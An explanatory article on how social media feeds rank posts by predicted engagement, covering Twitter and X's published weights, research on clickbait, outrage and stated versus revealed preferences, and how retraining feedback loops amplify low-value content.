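# Why feeds trained on clicks and retweets promote clickbait, and how they could be trained on human-rated principles instead

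## How does a social media feed decide which posts go first?

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). Software called a recommender selects and orders the posts separately for each person. On most large platforms, it does this by predicting whether that person will click, like, reply to or share a post with their own followers (a "retweet" on Twitter, now a "repost" on X). These recorded reactions, along with viewing time, are called engagement. Critics of this design argue that sensational posts get more engagement than people's own judgement of them would warrant. The main alternative is to have people rate posts against a written standard and train the recommender on those ratings.

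Order matters because few people reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The simplest order is chronological, with posts from followed accounts shown newest first. Twitter used something close to this until 2016. The chronological feed is still researchers' usual baseline for measuring amplification, which is how much more often a kind of post appears under one ranking than under another.

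### From star ratings to clicks

Some of the first recommenders asked people for ratings. GroupLens, which researchers built in 1994 for the Usenet discussion groups, let readers score articles from one to five, then used the scores of like-minded readers to predict how each person would rate articles they had not yet opened. Netflix did much the same with star ratings for films. In 2006 it released 100 million ratings by half a million of its users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate way of predicting ratings. All the leading entries used matrix factorisation. This method gives every film and every viewer a list of numbers, all of the same length. It chooses the numbers so that multiplying a viewer's list by a film's list entry by entry, and adding up the products, comes close to the rating that the viewer gave the film.

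Amazon's recommender of the late 1990s used purchases rather than ratings, and social media platforms also relied on users' behavior when they began ranking posts in the 2010s. A large part of the reason is that behavior produces far more data. The Netflix data contained about 200 ratings per person. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years generates data on more than half a million videos.

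Platforms also see reactions immediately, for every post they display. They get no such feedback on whether placing a particular post served their larger aims, such as keeping people happy enough to return. They therefore use engagement as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what they care about.

Switching from star ratings to clicks changed what the data meant. A star rating is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or liked when asked, while a click is a revealed preference, which has to be inferred from behaviour. The two often agree, but a person who opens an article, finds nothing worthwhile in it and leaves annoyed has still clicked, and that click looks the same in the log as any other.

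### Gathering posts and predicting reactions

A large platform has too many posts to examine each one closely every time someone opens the app. So the recommender starts with candidate generation, a fast, rough pass that narrows the posts to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower model then estimates how likely the viewer is to react to each candidate in each of several ways, based on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts.

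The model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes that its predictions should match, and the labels come from the feed itself. Each time the app displays a post, it logs the post, the viewer and the circumstances. For each possible reaction it also logs a 1 if the reaction happened and a 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap between prediction and record. A standard measure of that gap is the log loss,

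−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label (1 or 0) and p is the predicted probability. Over many similar cases the average loss is smallest when p equals the share of people who in fact reacted. Say that 1,000 similar people saw similar posts and 40 of them replied. The best prediction is 0.04, and it is 0.04 whether the forty wrote to thank the author or to insult them. A model can therefore predict replies perfectly and leave open whether the post was worth anybody's time.

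These labels are flawed even as records of behaviour. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a post there gets clicks partly because of its position. Engineers have to separate that effect from real interest. Posts the recommender never displays get no labels. The current ranking therefore shapes the behaviour used to train the next one, which engineers call a feedback loop.

Predictions for one person are also less accurate than you might expect from companies this large. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that people engage with under 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The method works better in aggregate, for finding posts that many people, or people in a particular niche, will react to.

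### Combining the predictions into one score

A feed needs a single order, so the recommender has to turn several probabilities into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

S = Σ w_k p_k

Here k runs over the kinds of reaction (like, repost, reply and so on), p_k is the predicted probability that this viewer will react to this post in way k, w_k is the weight of that reaction, and S is the post's score. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. The model learns the p_k from data, but the company's staff choose the w_k, and so decide how many likes a reply is worth. Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" had the same form, with an extra adjustment for how close the viewer was to the person posting.

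In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as a second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website that traces the numbers to Twitter's machine-learning code, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A repost had a weight of 1. These weights are no longer current, and the probabilities in the following example are invented. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a useful explainer, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. For a provocative post, the same viewer has a 3% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 4% chance of replying.

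| Post | Like: 0.5 × p | Repost: 1 × p | Reply: 13.5 × p | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.0675 | 0.1375 |
| Provocation | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.540 | 0.565 |

The viewer is over three times as likely to like the explainer and twice as likely to repost it, but the provocation scores four times as high. Replies make up 96% of its score. With these probabilities, the provocation ranks first whenever the reply weight is above about 1.3. Real probabilities are mostly smaller, but dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change the order.

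The example leaves out several terms of the real formula. Some were negative, for reactions such as reporting a post, and one gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. People who read the code disagreed at first about the value of a plain reply. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics repeated an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, but later tables put it at 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes.

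The provocation in the table is rage bait, a post written to provoke angry replies and reposts. Clickbait is a headline, image or post that draws more clicks than its content merits in the reader's own judgement. It withholds information or oversells the content, so the reader is disappointed only after clicking. It raises the click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who click on it) and is most common where clicks carry the most weight. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site until the company switched to predicted viewing time. Rage bait doesn't have to mislead anyone about its content, and it can rank highly without any clicks because the reply and repost terms raise its score. Changing the weights to reduce one may therefore have no effect on the other.

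### Filtering and testing

Regardless of score, filters remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked, and material that breaks the platform's rules. The recommender also spreads out posts by the same author or on the same topic, since a feed in strict order of score could consist largely of posts from one prolific account.

Engineers choose between versions of the ranking system by A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. Suppose a team is considering cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. It gives the new weight to a random 1% of users, keeps another random 1% on the old one, and after some weeks compares the two groups on time spent, replies written and the share of people who came back. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the weight. Such a test can detect slow effects that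 can't be seen in any single click, like people gradually leaving the app, if the company measures them and waits long enough.

Published code cannot replace these tests. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the release, the gain in audience could be smaller or larger than that, and only Twitter could know, if it had run the test.

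### What X has published in 2026

X offers the most detailed public example of such a system. It released the code of its default feed, For You, on 20 January 2026. Ten days earlier, its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish the code and to republish it every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The documentation issued with an update on 15 May describes the same stages as above (X, 2026). The candidates are recent posts by accounts that the viewer follows and posts found by searching the rest of the platform. The search uses a model that represents the viewer and every post as lists of numbers and picks the posts whose lists best match the viewer's, much as matrix factorisation matched people to films.

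The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. It takes as input the sequence of posts the viewer has liked, replied to and shared, together with the candidate posts. For each candidate, it predicts the probabilities of fifteen reactions, according to the May documentation. The later code covers about sixty outcomes, by the count in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August release. The engineers removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so the model learns relevance from past engagement alone. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would bring much clarity, partly because the Grok model's role in ranking posts was unclear.

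In its May documentation, X gave the weighted sum and stated that blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, but it didn't publish the values until 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report. The right-hand column below shows the predicted probability each action would need to change a post's score, up or down, by as much as a 10% chance of a like does.

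| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 | Probability with the same effect as a 10% chance of a like |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% |
| Repost | 1 | 5% |
| Follow the author | 4 | 1.25% |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 | 1% |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 0.25% |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.16% |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.12% |
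| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.09% |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.02% |

These weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, and the sum includes no count of past likes or reports. Many people misread them. Social Media Today described them as points "per action", and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). According to Antipov, X added a note to the code on 14 August to clarify this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would have no visible effect on the score.

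Under the August weights, the invented explainer from the earlier example scores 0.095 and the provocation scores 0.225, so the provocation still ranks first, but by less than in 2023. The penalties could reverse that order. The scores are equal if the viewer is 0.3 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on the provocation than on the explainer, and any larger difference puts the explainer first. How often this happens depends on how many annoyed people tap the button and how many reply instead. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, so the presence of penalties in a formula is weak evidence that they work.

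JOPR describes several adjustments that the system makes to the summed scores before it settles the final order. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with under 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, which gives newcomers a chance to collect some reactions. For original posts between people who follow each other, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20. The system then selects 50 posts and displays 35, using the spares to replace any that the last safety checks remove.

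The weights were not public in May but now are, while the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model are still not public. A similar gap drew complaints in 2023, when a programmer told Robison (2023) of *Fortune* that the real "magic" lay in models whose trained data Twitter had withheld. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use, as several readers objected in comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

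The values also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release, put the value of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72, after four increases in the penalty since August.

In October Musk announced two further changes: better predictions of how long people will view a post, and models that identify posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from likes, reposts and replies. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X had not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions would count relative to the old ones. Viewing time was already in the formula. The August code gave each predicted second a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds of expected viewing added as much as a like predicted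 with certainty. The new models also still rely on behaviour, without asking readers whether a post was worth finishing.

The December code targets bait more directly, using an automated check based on X's Grok model to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, the ranking ignores predicted replies to a post with the reply label, which amounts to setting w_k to zero for that post. Mick thought this was probably already in force but could not confirm it, because the public code is missing the last switch.

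## Why do clicks and retweets favour clickbait?

People click on posts, share them and reply to them for many reasons besides finding them worthwhile. Edwin Chen's *Moving Beyond CTR* (2014) describes cases in which counting clicks would mislead a company. When someone asks Google when Barack Obama was born, the ideal results page displays the answer, so a better search engine can get fewer clicks. Extra clicks on eBay may come from shoppers who can't find what they want. If Amazon replaced its related-book suggestions with pornography, its click-through rate (CTR) would rise sharply. And if Twitter optimised for retweets and favourites (its old word for likes), Chen expected it to show people one-liners and pictures of funny cats, though many users might prefer links to deeper stories that they would click less often.

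These are thought experiments. Chen, an engineer who had worked at Twitter and Google, has a stake in the proposed remedy of having people rate the suggestions, because Chen's company, Surge AI, sells human ratings. Independent researchers have since measured several of the effects. These differ between clicks, shares and replies, so this section discusses each reaction separately.

### Clicks come before the content

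Chen's post also gives a real example, in which a rater looked at three books that an online shop suggested to readers of a fantasy novel. Two were later volumes of series the rater had never started, but the panel of suggestions didn't show this. Chen reasoned that those books would therefore get as many clicks as first volumes. A click can only reflect what the person could see beforehand, which in a feed is the headline, the picture and perhaps the opening lines.

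*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs et al., 2023) measured how much a headline's wording affects clicks, using the archives of Upworthy, a news site that became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then tested the most promising ones by showing different headlines to random visitors. After filtering, the analysis covered 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the story's worth can't explain a difference in clicks between them.

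Click-through rates could differ widely between headlines for the same story. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a rate of 0.92%, while another that asked people who support the troops to give it 12 minutes had a rate of 0.21%. The average effect of a single word was much smaller. In a headline of about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. From the average rate of 1.39%, one more negative word brings the rate to about 1.42%, or about 320 extra clicks per million views. No reader would notice that difference, but a company that always picks the headline with the most clicks will drift toward negative wording.

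Among negative emotions, words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. The experiments establish that wording changes clicks when the story stays the same, but Robertson and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour and not how readers felt, so we don't know how many people regretted clicking. Headlines from later in the archive got fewer clicks, which hints at disappointment. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers.

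Some of the tests may not have been properly randomized. Matias (2024), who helped to build the archive, suspects that a caching fault showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. The *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* reports that 7,004 tests (22%) may have been affected, all between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without these tests and got nearly identical results.

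### How more engagement can mean less value

People can keep scrolling through a feed long after they would have liked to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating potato chips at a party. The host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest who emptied it wants more chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

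Their mathematical model treats each user as two selves who share one body. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences to be the person's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the person could have done with the time instead.
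- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the person moves on to the next post without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of these posts brings a net value of v − W. After that, the person would like to leave but stays as long as each post happens to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding up the two phases gives:

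posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p raises the first total and lowers the second. The table shows this for the invented values v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness p | Posts viewed per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

The user quits because the reflective self can foresee how a typical visit will go and decides whether to open the app at all. Once the expected value of a visit falls below zero, the user stays away. In this example, engagement climbs steadily as p increases, until visits reach a maximum of 15 posts at a p of about 0.83. Any further increase makes the user quit entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a company can change only p, the setting that produces the most engagement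 leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

Longer visits can also be better for the user. Suppose p is 0 and better content holds the reflective self's interest for 13 posts instead of 10. The visit is then as long as the one in the third row of the table, but it is worth 6.5 to the user instead of 2. A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the two cases, so both changes would do equally well in its A/B tests.

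Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants only to make its users happy but goes wrong by treating engagement as a measure of happiness. They also show that engagement can be a poor measure of happiness even when users don't act on impulse. A long series of instructional videos holds people for longer than one short video that answers their question, much as a worse search engine gets more clicks.

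The model is theoretical, with no data on how moreish real posts are. It also doesn't imply that every hook is bad, because posts that grab the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. In that case, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

### People share to take sides and reply to opponents

Shares are visible to others, so a retweet or repost can also show which side someone is on. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted the words in each post that referred to the opposing political side, such as "leftist" in a post by a conservative outlet. They compared how often people shared the posts, adjusting for follower count and for attached links,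 photos and videos.

Each word about the other side was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for a word of negative emotion and 10% for a word that combined emotion with moral judgement. Words about the account's own side made no significant difference. Posts about the other side also drew more comments, and each word about that side was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook.

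On Upworthy, by contrast, moral words made visitors less likely to click, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicks and shares differ because reading an article is private, while sharing it is public and affects a person's reputation and standing in a group. If they are right, a feed that ranks by clicks will promote a different kind of sensational post from one that ranks by shares.

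Rathje and colleagues' result is a correlation, and there are at least two other explanations for part of it. One is that some posts about opponents carried big news. For example, one of the most shared posts in the data simply announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. Famous names can't explain the whole pattern, though, because general labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing" were associated with 91% more shares per word. The other explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the platforms' recommenders helped decide which posts people saw and therefore could share. The 67% figure therefore reflects both people's own tastes and any boost from the ranking.

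People also show allegiance by expressing solidarity with their own side. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) examined 62,118 posts by 484 partisan US accounts from around July 2024. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement. But engagement with posts expressing solidarity surged among Republicans after the attempt to assassinate Trump, and among Democrats after Joe Biden ended his campaign for re-election.

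Replies have a problem of their own, since people often write them to object. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz, who study consumer behaviour, call this the confrontation effect. Their field studies used paid political posts shown to over half a million Americans on Facebook. According to ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, a seminar abstract, people were more likely to engage with a post for a cause they opposed than for one they supported. Conservatives, for example, engaged more with posts in favour of gun control than with posts against it. PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed* reports that Mochon and Schwartz wanted to explain why negative comments from opponents often dominated the online discussions they saw, even though earlier research had found that people tend to avoid views opposed to their own.

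The published paper contains six studies, including online experiments on the cause of the effect. According to the journal's summary (OBHDP, 2024), posts that contradicted people's beliefs provoked outrage, which raised engagement. Both were stronger when the topic mattered to people or the post seemed more threatening. The topics were politically charged, so the effect may be weaker or absent for posts about cooking or football.

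Together, the two lines of research suggest that attacks on political opponents do so well because allies repost them and opponents reply. If a recommender gives positive weight to both reposts and replies, both reactions lead it to show the post to more people, even when the replies are objections.

### Likes can stand in for replies

Li and Gao (2026) argue in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that giving more weight to reactions that take thought won't help much as long as the recommender adds up the predicted chances of each reaction. In a weighted sum, any reaction can make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, a 27-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like made up for a one-point drop in the chance of a reply, whether the post was likely to get many replies or almost none. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, after the economists'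 word for interchangeable goods, such as dollar bills.

Li and Gao class likes and retweets as fast reactions, because each takes one click and often no reading. Replies and quotes count as slow, because people have to read the post and write something. A post can rank highly on fast reactions alone. Li and Gao also prove that any formula with fixed exchange rates between reactions puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so avoiding this problem requires a formula without fixed rates.

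A study of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election compared low-credibility posts, which linked to websites with a poor record of accuracy, with posts that linked to mainstream news and were matched on total engagement. On the average low-credibility post, replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46% on the average mainstream post, so low-credibility posts relied more on fast reactions.

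Li and Gao then built a simplified copy of Twitter's 2023 recommender, trained it on these posts and simulated how far posts would spread under different scoring formulas. Their preferred formula multiplies the usual sum by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks when the predicted slow reactions fall below a threshold. Low-credibility posts lost 3% to 8% of their share of exposure, depending on the threshold. Changing the weights worked much less well, and 74% of the 2,083 sets of weights shifted exposure toward low-credibility posts. The weights that X published in August 2026, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, made no significant difference.

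The paper's title overstates this result. In the real data, posts with low-credibility links received about a third as many views on average as posts with mainstream links, so their "advantage" is relative to what they would get under a stricter formula. The credibility labels also apply to websites rather than individual claims. When Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 of the posts, their formula did not demote the misleading ones any more than the rest.

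A bigger problem is that Li and Gao count every reply as thoughtful, which conflicts with the confrontation effect. In the earlier example, the provocative post had a 4% chance of a reply and the useful explainer only 0.5%, so their formula would hold the explainer back more than the provocative post. They tried three other ways of dividing fast reactions from slow ones, and low-credibility posts did worse each time, but we can't infer from this what would happen to rage bait. Their mathematical point still holds that a weighted sum can't require considered reactions, however much weight it gives them.

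### Is behaviour more honest than a survey?

An economist might reply that behaviour is still the best evidence of what people want. People give up nothing by what they say in a survey, and they like to present themselves as more serious than they are, whereas a click takes at least a little of their time. On this view, a person who says they want long articles about policy but opens celebrity gossip every evening has revealed a preference for gossip, and the recommender is right to supply it. Robertson and colleagues also lean towards this view, treating private clicks as evidence of what people want to attend to, as distinct from what they want others to think they attend to. Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, as Kleinberg and colleagues concede.

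The objection is partly right. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The disagreement is partly over whether real feeds meet those conditions. A feed that mixes friends' news with strangers' quarrels seems unlikely to, though their paper doesn't measure this.

I think the stronger reply concerns what a choice can reveal.

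A choice shows what someone preferred among the options they had, as they understood them. A person who clicks on a misleading headline preferred the article it promised. A person who answers an insulting post preferred answering to staying silent, but the recommender treats the reply as if they had also chosen to see the post. That is a mistake even if survey answers reveal nothing about what people want.

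Evidence from outside the feed also suggests that high engagement doesn't always mean people are better off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. They propose using surveys alongside behavioural data, as a check on it. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower people's satisfaction with their visits, a company should rely on engagement less. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed.

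In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content but might reinforce echo chambers.

### What young news readers say they want

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with in a feed with what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources any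 more than with low-quality ones.

Twenty participants then did an hour-long interview, in which they built a news feed for an imaginary person about their own age, choosing from 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random selections did. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a guiding value, and five mentioned entertainment. Many also wanted a balance of political views, and one put Fox News and CNN side by side to achieve it. Their feeds mixed the two political sides about as much as the engagement ranking did. This is some evidence against the worry about echo chambers, although the researchers had deliberately included posts from both sides.

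One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone". Another once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received a flood of similar ones. They still wanted some fun in their feeds, however. One participant made room for entertainment but excluded posts that were "throwing insults back and forth".

We can't tell from the study how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had shown one. The

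 threshold was also low: a person had to engage with a low-quality post and then give that kind of content no more than one coin. With ten coins for eight posts, one coin is only slightly below the average. Participants built the feed for someone else, which the researchers intended to reduce the pressure to look good, but their choices may reflect what they thought people ought to read rather than what they wanted for themselves.

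Four of the twenty participants built feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention.

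## How does retraining on clicks make the bias grow?

A feed would favour clickbait even if engineers trained its model only once, because an accurate predictor of clicks scores clickbait highly. But platforms keep retraining their models, which adds a feedback loop. In 2023 Twitter described its ranking model as "continuously trained on Tweet interactions".

A wrong objective and a feedback loop are separate faults, though critics of feeds often conflate them. The objective is wrong if engineers train a model to predict clicks when they want posts worth reading. There is a loop if the model's own choices produce the data it learns from. A model trained on clicks from a randomly ordered feed has the wrong objective but no loop. Training on readers' honest ratings improves the objective, but there is still a loop if people only rate the posts the model already puts at the top. Collecting clicks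 on neglected posts can correct errors caused by the loop, but the model is still trained to predict clicks, so it may only get better at finding clickbait.

### Once round the loop

Each round has five steps:

1. **Exposure.** The recommender scores the candidate posts and puts some of them on people's screens.
2. **Reaction.** People click on some of these posts, especially those near the top.
3. **Log.** The app records which of the displayed posts got clicks, and nothing about the posts it left out.
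4. **Retraining.** The platform adjusts the model to fit the new log.
5. **New exposure.** The adjusted model fills the feed again, with more of whatever did well.

The feed may also create a slower loop by changing people's habits. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes a cycle between what people engage with, what the recommender shows them and what they think. Someone whose feed is full of political quarrels may come to care more about them, and then click on more of them.

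An invented example shows how quickly the five steps can change a feed. Suppose the feed has only two kinds of posts, clickbait and informative posts. People click on 6% of the clickbait they see and 4% of the informative posts. When asked afterwards to rate what the posts were worth from 0 to 1, they give clickbait 0.2 on average and informative posts 0.8. Clickbait starts with 10% of the feed. In each later round, its share of the feed equals its share of the clicks in the round before.

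Out of 1,000 posts displayed in the starting feed, 100 are clickbait and get 6 clicks, while 900 are informative and get 36. Clickbait has won 6 of the 42 clicks, so it gets 14.3% of the next feed. In general, the ratio of clickbait to informative posts grows by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, every round:

clickbait ÷ informative posts after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

| Rounds completed | Clickbait's share of the feed | Average click-through rate | Average value to readers |
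|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 4.3% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.4% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 4.9% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 86.5% | 5.7% | 0.28 |

After ten rounds, clicks are up by more than a third and value is down by more than 60%. An A/B test comparing any round with the one before would favour the newer version if the company measured only clicks.

The problem starts before the loop. A perfect predictor of clicks would fill the whole feed with clickbait in the first round if there were enough of it among the candidates. The loop produces nearly the same feed gradually, so there is never a sudden change to notice. If the recommender divided up the feed by value instead of clicks, the same loop would help readers, reducing clickbait from 10% to 2.7% after one round and 0.7% after two.

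The most important simplification is that the recommender counts total clicks rather than clicks per display. A model that learned click rates would get 6% and 4% in every round, so it would not favour clickbait more strongly just because more people had seen it. Real systems mostly predict rates, but counts can still affect what they recommend. In 2023, for example, Twitter matched posts to communities of users partly by how popular each post currently was in that community.

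The example also assumes that click rates stay constant, although readers may tire of a style, as they perhaps did with Upworthy's headlines. It leaves out disappointed users who quit, penalties for reported posts, and people who respond to the ranking by posting more clickbait. Stray and colleagues note that real feedback loops eventually level off, for instance because the recommender enforces some variety or because people have limited time.

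### Position bias and posts that nobody sees

A model that learns rates can still go wrong, because the log is a distorted record of what people like. One cause is position bias, the extra attention that posts near the top receive. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* by giving 432 Americans lists of ten news articles in random order. Each step up the list raised an article's chance of a click by about 9%, which compounds to about 2.2 times as many clicks for first place as for tenth. If a recommender were trained on such clicks without correcting for position, it would overrate an article that happened to start at the top and would tend to keep it there.

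Engineers could use these figures to correct for position by counting each click on a post in tenth place as 2.2 clicks on a post in first place. This correction doesn't help posts that nobody saw, because they have no clicks to count.

New posts can disappear in this way through bad luck. Suppose a recommender shows each new post to 50 people and drops it if none of them clicks. At the click rates in the example, it would drop 13% of informative posts and 4.5% of clickbait. It would never correct these mistakes, because it wouldn't show a dropped post again. When it overrates a post, it shows the post widely and soon logs how few people click, which tends to correct the error. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates.

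The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving some places in the feed to posts whose appeal is still uncertain. X's boost for little-seen posts by small accounts has this effect.

Early luck can also create large differences between equally good posts. Suppose two posts start with one click each, and the chance that the next click goes to a given post equals its share of the clicks so far. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, the first post's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Half the time, one of the posts ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks, only because it happened to get more of the early ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a loop can settle at a biased result even when there was no initial bias to amplify.

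The same thing can happen to people. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), groups that a recommender serves poorly produce less data, which makes its recommendations to them even worse.

Retraining a recommender can make people's choices more alike even as each person's choices become more varied. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports simulations of online shopping in which the recommender was regularly retrained. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products than before, but for most of the recommenders tested, total purchases became more concentrated on a few items.

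More accurate predictions may not stop the bias from growing. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) studies mathematically what happens when people's interests shift in response to recommendations. A model that predicted interests perfectly often drove them to an extreme quickly. The best remedies were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new items to the pool at a steady or increasing rate.

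### When the most active readers set the order

The clickbait example treats all readers as alike, but some people like and share far more than others. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, modelled what this does to a news feed. The news is about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Readers' opinions form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions that articles take. Readers arrive one after another, and the model makes three assumptions about what happens next:

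- **Clicking.** Each reader clicks on one article. Most prefer articles on their own side, and articles near the top get more clicks. Before clicking, readers can tell which side an article is on but not how extreme it is.
- **Highlighting.** After reading, some people "highlight" the article, which means liking or sharing it. They do so only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more often than moderates.
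- **Ranking.** A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η (the Greek letter eta). The next reader sees the articles in order of popularity.

Germano and colleagues then derive an approximate formula for where clicks end up in the long run:

clicks on articles at position y ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common articles at position y are, and μ(y) is how many highlights they get per click. Suppose extreme articles get 0.4 highlights per click and moderate ones get 0.1. If η is 0, the first factor is 1 for both, so neither gains an advantage. If η is 5, the factor is 3 for extreme articles and 1.5 for moderate ones, so extreme articles get twice as many clicks relative to their number. This advantage stays below four to one however large η becomes. The feed becomes distorted, but extreme articles don't take it over completely, whereas clickbait eventually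 does in the earlier example.

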